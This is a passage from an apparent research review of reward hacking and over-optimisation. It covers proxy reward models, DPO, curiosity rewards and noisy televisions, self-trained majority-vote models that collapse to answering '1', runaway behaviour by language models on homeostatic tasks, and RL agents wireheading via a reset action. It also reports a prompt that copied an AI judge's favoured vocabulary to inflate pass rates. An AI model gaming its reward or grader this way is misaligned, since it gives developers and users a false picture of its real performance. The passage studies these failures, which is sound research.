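Gold reward also followed several patterns in practice. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy models with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, then used each proxy to choose the highest-scoring of up to 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs, gold reward rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, more markedly when a quarter of the labels were wrong or the dataset was small. In others, it fell from the first extra answer. In a few, it stayed flat or declined over small and medium numbers of answers and then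 suddenly improved. They call this "reward grokking" and do not explain it.

### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can push a system towards a higher score by training its weights, selecting among its outputs, or rewriting the prompt it always works from. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods. It starts from a claim in a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), that reward hacking inevitably follows from reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimising it. Wahi objects that a simple score can sometimes rank everything correctly, so the simplification alone doesn't show that reward hacking will follow.

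Wahi's main illustration is a calculation, not an experiment on language models. It has five possible outputs and two faulty proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Training is represented by an idealised method that can shift probability freely between outputs, and selection by best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws. A prompt is represented by a single dial that can move probability only a limited way along a fixed direction, from a towards e or back. The average true value is 0.31 at the start and then changes as follows:

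| Method | Highest with proxy A | Final with proxy A | Final with proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, training and selection find the good output c before the bad ones, so results improve and then get worse. The prompt dial has too limited a range to do much harm. With proxy B, the error affects half of all outputs before any optimisation. Training and selection make things worse from the start, and the prompt, despite its limited range, ends up worse than training and nearly as bad as selection. Limiting how far a system can move therefore only protects against errors that are far from where it starts.

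KL divergence can mislead here. In another small example, three outputs start out equally likely and are equally worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. If a system shifts to producing the first output 70% of the time and the others 15% each, its KL divergence from the starting distribution is 0.28 nats, yet it is less exposed to the proxy's error because it produces the second output less often. Raising the second output from 33% to 40%, at the expense of the third, increases that exposure with a divergence of only 0.013 nats.

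Wahi also describes a real case of prompt optimisation, in which an automatic judge checked a system's explanations of the defects it found. One change to the prompt copied vocabulary the judge rewarded and raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is reward hacking without over-optimisation, because the score lost its meaning but nothing else of value was lost.

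### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some training methods do not use a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on pairs of answers. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. Removing the reward model may not prevent over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat ones written by people. Win rates rose and then fell as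 KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most of the largest models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. But a parabola in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, did about equally well, so these results don't show which formula is right. Win rates didn't always rise and then fall. The smallest models got worse almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

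Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to training data that leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. Every model that gives those two answers the same probability then fits the data equally well. The model could produce each of them half the time, or almost always produce the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

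The closest thing to a separate proxy score in these experiments is how accurately the trained model predicts which answer people preferred. At any given model size, this accuracy had no clear relation to the win rate, so a developer watching the training statistics would have had no warning that quality was falling. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found the same kind of decline under a weak KL constraint in most of the methods it compared, including ones designed to prevent it. Its own method and one other avoided the decline.

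### The gold reward is also a model

In nearly all of these experiments, "true value" means a score from another model. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want. That mismatch can be large. In their riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so by that measure going from 10 draws to 30,000 improved the answer, though most people would disagree.

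The substitution could also make proxies look safer than they are. Gao and colleagues' proxies and gold model came from the same family, and models with a common background may share mistakes that people would not make. An optimiser that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so the exploit looks like progress. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different families, but they too leave tests that use human preferences or actually train the language model to future work.

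None of the experiments shows an optimiser pursuing a proxy without limit. Best-of-n stops after n draws, a number the researchers choose. Gao and colleagues write that their β term implies an unlimited loss as optimisation continues, but they are extrapolating from a curve fitted to values of d up to about 3. By the KL formula, reaching d = 10 would take about 7 × 10⁴³ draws. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so best-of-n must eventually settle on the one the reward model scores highest, and the true value of its output then stops falling. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL divergence levelled off when the penalty on it was strong, but without a penalty it kept growing until the researchers ended the run.

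## Experiments with training signals that need no labels

A reward model is based on people's preferences between answers. Other training methods use no outside judgement and calculate the reward from the learner's own predictions or answers. These rewards are very easy to produce, but a learner that is wrong can receive as much reward as one that is right.

### Rewards for surprise

An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a maze may wander for a very long time before it has anything to learn from. Curiosity rewards fill that gap. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and earns more when the prediction is worse:

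reward = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

This reward ought to limit itself. As the agent learns to predict one room, the reward there shrinks and other rooms become more attractive.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested curiosity rewards in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, without giving the agents the score or telling them when a game had ended. One version of the agent still scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and another discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Agents learned to stay alive because dying sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity tends to raise the score because game designers lead players through a series of new things. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse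 than a random one.

### The noisy television

Curiosity rewards don't fade away when the next observation is random, because learning can't remove prediction error that comes from chance. Suppose an action switches a television to one of 16 channels, each equally likely. The best possible prediction gives every channel a probability of 1/16, so the reward settles at log 16, or about 2.77 per switch. In general, the average reward under a perfect model equals the entropy of the next observation, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Burda and colleagues add that a weak model or hidden information can have the same effect even when the world is not truly random.

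The researchers tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, but in long enough runs some curious agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, so they did better than agents without curiosity.

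An agent can also have reason to leave a reward that never runs out if another reward is worth more. Suppose a screen yields 0.01 per step, and each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. Watching forever is then worth 1 in total, which is no more than the agent would get by reaching the goal at once. An agent that values only surprise doesn't have this reason to leave if it finds nothing more surprising than the screen.

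*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how little an agent can learn in the meantime. Its environment is a grid of 900 cells, each with an observation of 200 numbers. Half of the cells are predictable. In the other half, every number is randomly 0 or 1 on each visit, so the best guess is always one half, and the error averages at least about √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. After 35,000 steps, agents rewarded for raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable cells. This is about the same as the lowest average error possible on the random cells, which suggests that the agents had learned almost nothing about the predictable ones.

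### Making the screen boring

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber used prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the first fix for this problem, proposed the same year, was to reward the agent for reducing its errors over time. A random screen produces large errors but no lasting improvement, so the agent eventually gets no reward for watching it. *Curiosity-Critic* develops this idea by rewarding cumulative improvement in the agent's predictions.

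Another method, random network distillation, gives the agent something it can always learn to predict. A second neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each observation into a list of numbers that the agent has to predict. The same image always produces the same list, so familiar images stop being rewarding even if they appear in a random order. Pseudo-count methods instead estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. The 2021 paper's own method estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the error that learning cannot remove.

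*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) proposes rewarding the agent for changes in prediction error. The error rises when the agent turns to the television and falls when it looks away, so looking away cancels the reward it gained by turning to the screen. The paper also points out that an agent that ignores a screen flipping between a few preset images could still get stuck forever at one that keeps showing new images. Random network distillation has this weakness, because each new image gives the agent something new to learn, and it stops only if the new images run out.

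### Training on the majority answer

Questions with known answers are scarce for training language models, because difficult ones are expensive to write and check. One way around this is to have the model answer each question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward every response that agrees with it. Answers that a model gives consistently are more often right, so agreement is a reasonable proxy for correctness, at least at first.

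*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train models on a test's questions without the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers, which decided the vote, and then trained on 32 of them. The table gives the accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that is now much less capable than the best models.

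| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics of mixed difficulty) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Such a model can do better than its own original majority vote. On AMC, a smaller model's single answers ended up over 20 percentage points more accurate than its initial majority vote. The votes improved as the model did, which gave it better labels to train on.

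The method also worked where the votes were mostly wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Suppose that of 100 answers, 17 agree on a wrong number, 5 are correct, and the remaining 78 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The method wrongly rewards the 17 and wrongly gives the 5 nothing, but it correctly gives the 78 nothing. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward based on a wrong majority answer a "lucky hit".

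This accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because all 17 of the rewarded answers are wrong. It also depends on the answers disagreeing with each other, and training removes that disagreement. Once 90 of the 100 answers agree on the wrong number, at most 10% of the rewards can be right.

Gains were smaller on harder questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 25.9% to 71.2% accuracy on the easiest level of MATH-500, and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest questions shrank from about 2,340 tokens (word fragments) to 620. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from finishing within the limit.

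### How a wrong majority becomes unanimous

Suppose a model faces ten questions, each with one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. It gives the correct answer 60% of the time on six of them and 40% of the time on the other four. It samples enough answers to each question that the majority vote always picks the likelier one.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which the majority answer earns 1, other answers earn 0, and a penalty of strength β applies to KL divergence from the previous round's model. In each round, the model that maximises the reward minus this penalty has its odds of giving the majority answer multiplied by e^(1/β). With β at about 1.44, the odds double every round.

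| Round | Agreement with the majority | Correct on the six | Correct on the four | Average accuracy | Chance that any of 32 answers is right, on the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 8% | 58% | 92% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 60% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 60% | 2% |

Average accuracy rises because the majority is right on most of the questions. If it had been wrong on six of the ten, average accuracy would have fallen from 48% to 40%. But even when accuracy rises, the model almost stops producing correct answers to some questions. At the start, anyone who could check answers could have found a correct one for all ten questions by sampling 32 times. After ten rounds, the same method would nearly always fail on four of them.

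He and colleagues offer a proof that the majority's share converges to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises every round. These assumptions are slightly too weak, because the share could rise by smaller and smaller steps and level off below 1, but the conclusion does hold for full updates like those in the table.

Adding more samples makes the vote wrong more often. On each of the four questions, it picks the wrong answer about 68% of the time with 5 samples and about 95% of the time with 65. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, more samples make the vote settle on the model's most likely answer, whether right or wrong. They add that a wrong majority generally can't be detected without outside information, because a decisive wrong vote looks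 just like a decisive right one.

### Answering "1" to everything

The ten-question example treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question, which allows a much worse outcome. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers to three sets of questions and tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. On two of the sets, it did about as well as training with the correct answers.

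The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 difficult problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the agreement reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model's final answer to every problem was 1, surrounded by stray text. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, although the correct answer is 8.

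If the model always answers 1, every response agrees with the majority and earns the full reward. Zuo and colleagues had written that majority voting mitigates reward hacking, but here it produced both reward hacking and over-optimisation.

Training included a KL penalty throughout, but it was tiny. If the penalty measures distance from the original model and the majority answer stays fixed, training can multiply the odds of that answer by at most e^(1/β), however long it lasts. In the ten-question example, agreement would stop at 75%. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the maximum factor e^1000.

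### Confidence as the reward

Training can also reward a model's confidence, without any vote. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three such rewards. Two favour low entropy, which means probability concentrated on few continuations. The third, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from giving every token equal probability. The models trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, and the table shows their accuracy on MATH-500.

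| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | Self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Entropy per token | 59.1% | 72.2% | 78.8% |

The first model improved for about 20 steps and then became worse than at the start. The second, a version already trained to follow instructions, got worse from the beginning. The third had been trained on a lot of mathematics before the experiment and kept improving. The last also gained on MATH-500, but on the harder AIME 2025 it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% by step 20 and then fell to 30.8%.

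Zhang and colleagues found that over the first 20 steps, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, while its correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. The model had learned to format its answers correctly, not to solve more problems. By step 40, correct answers in any format had fallen to 261. The paper gives this last figure as 235, but its breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.

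The models also used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often mark a change of mind. In one example, the task was to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps with an entropy reward, it gave that answer promptly. After 80 steps, it added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5, got −5 instead of −13, and finished without checking.

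### How far label-free training scales

He et al. tested whether better settings would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even the most stable one collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

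The rewards failed in different ways. One was based on the probability of the whole response. Each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so the model learned to give answers that were too short. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Rewards based on majority voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly.

Unusually, training was more stable with less data. Over 600 training steps, models trained on 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues think a small set leads a model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. They measured a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512, but a twofold difference between two small numbers is weak evidence for this explanation.

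In another test, they picked 32 questions on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more confident in its wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC improved. That would make sense if much of the early gain comes from general habits, such as finishing an answer in the right format. When they trained on 25 questions one at a time with an entropy reward, the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one, and whether it was right did not change on the other 22.

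He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their results support. In one of their own models, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen already trained on worked reasoning, most rewards stayed accurate throughout the experiment. The time to collapse varied so much between models that the researchers propose using it as a test. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

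### Where the training ends

Majority-vote training eventually stops changing the model. The algorithm that Shafayat and colleagues used compares the reward for each answer with the average reward for the other answers to the same question. When all 32 answers agree, each earns a reward of 1, so the differences are all zero and that question no longer affects the model. On a test of only 30 questions, this happened before the model could drift towards giving the same answer to every question, and accuracy stayed high.

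Unanimity is therefore an equilibrium whether the answer is right or wrong. A language model rewarded for agreement among its own answers reaches its maximum reward and stays there, even if it answers 1 to every question. A curious agent watching a random television reaches no such equilibrium. However well it learns to predict, each change of channel brings as much reward on average as the last, so it may keep watching indefinitely.

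*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies how to make this equilibrium unstable. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a question has n possible answers, the reward for each answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. If c is below 1/n, the answer that was initially most likely nearly always ends up dominant. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), all the answers end up equally likely. Between these limits, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. For ten answers, the limits are 0.10 and about 0.28.

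Exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so it can keep the right answer from disappearing but cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. Hwang and Hwang gave rare answers a bonus during majority-vote training on MATH-500. This prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 answers was correct, but single answers became less accurate.

Another option is to stop the model from changing its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed during training. Answering 1 to everything would then have matched few of the labels, and training stayed stable with similar gains. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise separates the reward from the model's current state, and compares answers across different views of the same data. But fixed labels stay wrong wherever the original model's majority answer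 was wrong.

A reward needs information that the vote lacks to correct a wrong majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with an outside tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. An experiment by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic, so they had the model judge its own attempts. It learned more this way than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model found ways to exploit them, but they then partly recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-trained model succeeded with both wordings of the checking prompt that they tried, but a model without that training succeeded with only one.

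## Experiments with goals that can be satisfied

The reward for watching a random television never runs out. A designer could instead give the goal a satiation point, as in a thermostat set to 20 degrees, where 15 is too cold and 25 is too hot. A goal that penalises both too little and too much of something is called a homeostatic objective. Such a goal seems to remove the paperclip machine's incentive to keep going, but in two sets of experiments, systems failed at homeostatic objectives even though better behaviour would have earned them more reward.

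### Reward for getting closer to a target

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put this kind of goal into mathematical form to explain how animals learn to meet their bodily needs. They describe the body as a list of numbers hᵢ, such as temperature and glucose level, each with a setpoint hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its setpoints:

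D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With n = m = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose there is only one variable, the drive is the distance from the setpoint, and an animal is 4 units short of food. A meal of 3 units brings it to 1 unit short and earns a reward of 3. A second identical meal takes it 2 units past the setpoint and earns −1.

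Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints over time, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel out, so the total reward depends only on the first and last states. An animal that is 4 units short and eats them at once earns 4. One that first starves until it is 50 units short and then recovers completely loses 46 and gains 50, which also totals 4. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, and the second animal starves in one step and recovers in the next, its total falls to −1.

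*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents safety tests, set on small grids, for goals that can be satisfied. In one, an agent scores points for eating but loses points if the food in its body falls below or rises above a safe range. Another adds drink and scores it separately, because extra food does not make up for a lack of water. Later versions include gold and silver coins, which the agent can collect without limit but should not collect at the expense of food and drink. Pihlakas argues that the scoring should make specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, impossible in these environments. This argument concerns which behaviour earns the most points, and an agent may still fail to learn that behaviour.

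### Two language models and a target of 100

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and gave similar tasks to language models as text. They ran ten trials of 100 steps on each of two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model saw the current state and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. It could also see the earlier steps, although the current state was enough to choose well.

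| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows faster when more of it remains | GPT-4o mini took too little and Haiku too much, but neither wiped out the crop |
| Keep one variable near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two variables near their targets | Both sometimes pushed one variable far past its target |
| Collect two resources with diminishing returns | Both often collected only one |

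In the two-variable task, variables A and B both start at their target of 100. Each changes randomly at every step, drifting slightly downward on average, and the model can add any amount to either. A variable incurs no penalty within a small band around its target. Outside the band, the model loses reward whether the variable is too low or too high, and it sees a separate reward for each variable. It can't enter negative numbers, so it can correct an excess only by adding nothing and waiting.

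The reward rule for collecting resources has no target. The model divides up to 10 units per step between two resources, whose totals start at 110 and 120. Each further unit of a resource adds less reward than the one before, so the model gets more reward by keeping the totals even.

One GPT-4o mini run in the two-variable task went wrong like this:

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A, relative to target | B, relative to target |
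|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | +3 | +33 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

From step 31, the model's answers for B rose in fives from 15 to 325, with a few pauses. Those 63 numbers add up to 10,710, nearly all of the final excess. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say this acceleration "goes on indefinitely", although the run ended after 100 steps.

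The model still regulated A, keeping it within 10 of its target in every step that the paper prints. From step 8 onwards, it added only to A whenever A was below its target, and otherwise added to B. The model therefore seems to have handled A correctly in this run, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe such failures as a collapse into maximising a single objective.

Two other GPT-4o mini runs were less extreme. In one, both variables stayed close to target for about 40 steps. B then climbed to 232 above its target, but the model's answers shrank again and the excess levelled off. In the other, the model waited while B fell from 48 to 31 above target, then added 5 at nearly every step until B was 131 above. All the printed examples of runaway behaviour in this task come from GPT-4o mini, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that both models pushed a variable far beyond its target.

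Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually do not recover once they fail in this way, but this is partly due to the rules of the task. If the random changes are spread evenly between −7 and 5, the range that appears in the printed runs, a variable falls by about 1 per step on average. Even if a model stopped adding to a variable 100 units above target, the variable would take about 100 steps to return. The stronger evidence of failure is that the models kept adding when the variable was already far too high.

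The resource task produced a milder failure. Haiku began by dividing its 10 units fairly evenly, but by step 11 it was giving all of them to the first resource. It ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. For illustration, suppose that the value of each total is its natural logarithm. Haiku's choices then gained about 2.5, roughly a quarter less than the 3.4 possible with an even split. Results improved when the prompt told models that balancing the totals was beneficial. Even then, one GPT-4o mini run went from an even split to 0 and 10 within six steps and stayed there.

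### Why the models kept adding

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest four explanations. One is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its recent answers instead of responding to the current state. This fits the sequence of fives well, and also the GPT-4o mini run with the hint, where the amounts for the first resource were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 for the rest of the run. In the crop task, the same model repeated the harvests 2, 3 and 4 long after the crop had reached its maximum size. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours this explanation, but leaves open why the runaway failures appear only with several objectives.

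Another suggestion is that models fall back on maximisation when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually rewards getting more. If so, it is odd that GPT-4o mini kept A so close to its target while B grew uncontrollably.

The third explanation is that developers may train models on a weighted sum of several rewards, with no diminishing returns for any of them. In the resource task, an equally weighted sum would score every division of the 10 units the same. That could explain why a model doesn't balance the two totals, but not why it moves from an even split to 0 and 10. The explanation fits the two-variable task even less well, since adding to B did nothing for A.

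Long repetitive tasks may change a model's internal state in a way that resembles human boredom or fatigue, though Pihlakas and Kuriakose urge caution about such comparisons.

To test whether self-imitation causes the failures, Pihlakas (2025), in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, proposes showing a model only the current state, without its earlier answers. If self-imitation is the cause, the failures should largely disappear. If the model still adds to a variable that is far above target, the failures must have another cause. Pihlakas also plans an automatic "Runaway Index" that would measure how often and how early such failures occur.

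Such a measure would fill a gap in the existing results. Pihlakas and Kuriakose annotated the failures by hand and report no aggregate scores, so readers have to go through the raw logs to find out how many trials failed. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averaging the runs would hide the failures, because they start at different steps and can affect either variable. That is a good reason not to average, but counting the failed trials would have avoided the problem.

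The results also come from two small models that are about two years old, and a search for replications on 2026 models found none. The results show that a language model can stay near a known target for dozens of steps and then go far past it. They give little idea of how often this happens, or whether current models do it at all.

### A reward that can never exceed 0.75

Unlike the language models in *BioBlue*, which received no training on the tasks, the agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) learned from a homeostatic reward. In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640, so a fast solution earns nearly 1. The agent sees only a small area in front of it and has seven possible actions.

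The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount per step and stays between 0 and 1. Seeing a new view lowers the first need by 0.1. Picking something up, or opening or closing a door, resets the corresponding need to 0. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The homeostatic reward at each step is the fall in the drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's definition.

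However long an episode lasts, these rewards can't add up to more than 0.75. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D_T for the drive after the last step, T. The total is then

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because every drive in between appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The drive is never negative, so the total is at most D₀, or 0.75.

The limit still holds if each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. D₁ now appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Later drives leave similar negative terms, so the discounted total is

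D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

Every term after D₀ reduces the total, so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its needs low throughout the episode. Keramati and Gutkin proved this link between reward and stability.

Metoyer then let some agents cheat by making an action that otherwise did nothing set all three needs to 0. Unlike the noisy television, this action can give only a limited total reward. Taking it at the first step earns the full 0.75, and each later use can only earn back what the agent has lost since the last one. For example, if the needs grow by 1/160 per step, the drive rises to about 0.012 in the ten steps after a use. The agent loses 0.012 as this happens and regains it by taking the action again.

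Solving the task therefore earns much more than pressing the reset repeatedly. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. An agent that presses the reset once and then reaches the goal in 17 steps, the typical length of the shortest route, earns at least 1.69 before discounting. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the task after the experiments finished. At the growth rates used with the reset action, the best solution found for each layout earned at least 1.46 after discounting and used the reset only once or twice.

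### Agents that settled without solving

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. Some runs used advantage normalisation, which rescales the learning signals in each batch of experience to a standard size. The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task in each setting.

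| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | With the reset action | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 | 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 | 11 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In a second task, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball, none of 20 runs succeeded with the reset action, and all 20 succeeded without it.

Metoyer calls this behaviour wireheading, meaning that a system stimulates its own reward channel instead of doing what the reward is for. But the agents did not press the reset compulsively. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press it on 14% of steps. The median rate in the four settings was between 6% and 27%, and the agents' choices of action remained almost as varied as random ones. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about 15%. Metoyer's more careful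 summary is that the agents failed to learn the task and that their rate of pressing depended on how fast the needs grew.

The trained agents still kept their needs low. When Metoyer ran them again on the 200 layouts, they collected 93–96% of the maximum homeostatic reward, but their total reward was about 0.7, less than half of what the best solutions earned.

Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent acting at random still presses about 91 times in a full episode, which is probably enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the homeostatic reward before it has learned anything. Further training then mostly teaches it when to press. The frequent small rewards from pressing may also drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

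The reset also removes most of the guidance the needs provide. Without the reset, an agent that picks up the key for the first time early in an episode earns about 0.25 for satisfying that need. Ten steps after a reset, at the slower growth rate, the same action earns only about 0.004. This would explain why agents with a reset do worse than agents whose needs guide them to the key and the door. It does not explain why they also do worse than agents with no homeostatic reward. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 such agents solved the task, compared with 1 of 20 that had the reset and slowly growing needs. The difference could arise because frequent small rewards drown out the rare large one, but the experiments do not show whether this happens.

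### A price for each press

Charging for the reset made the agents learn the task again. The table gives results for the slower growth rate with normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, Metoyer calculated that an ideal agent would stop using the reset once the penalty per press exceeded about 0.011. At 0.01, it would press once and then go to the goal, but the trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode and usually failed. At 0.1, the penalties from pressing at random for a full episode would total about 9, far more than the agent could gain from anything else. All 20 runs learned the task at this higher penalty, although more slowly than without a reset action.

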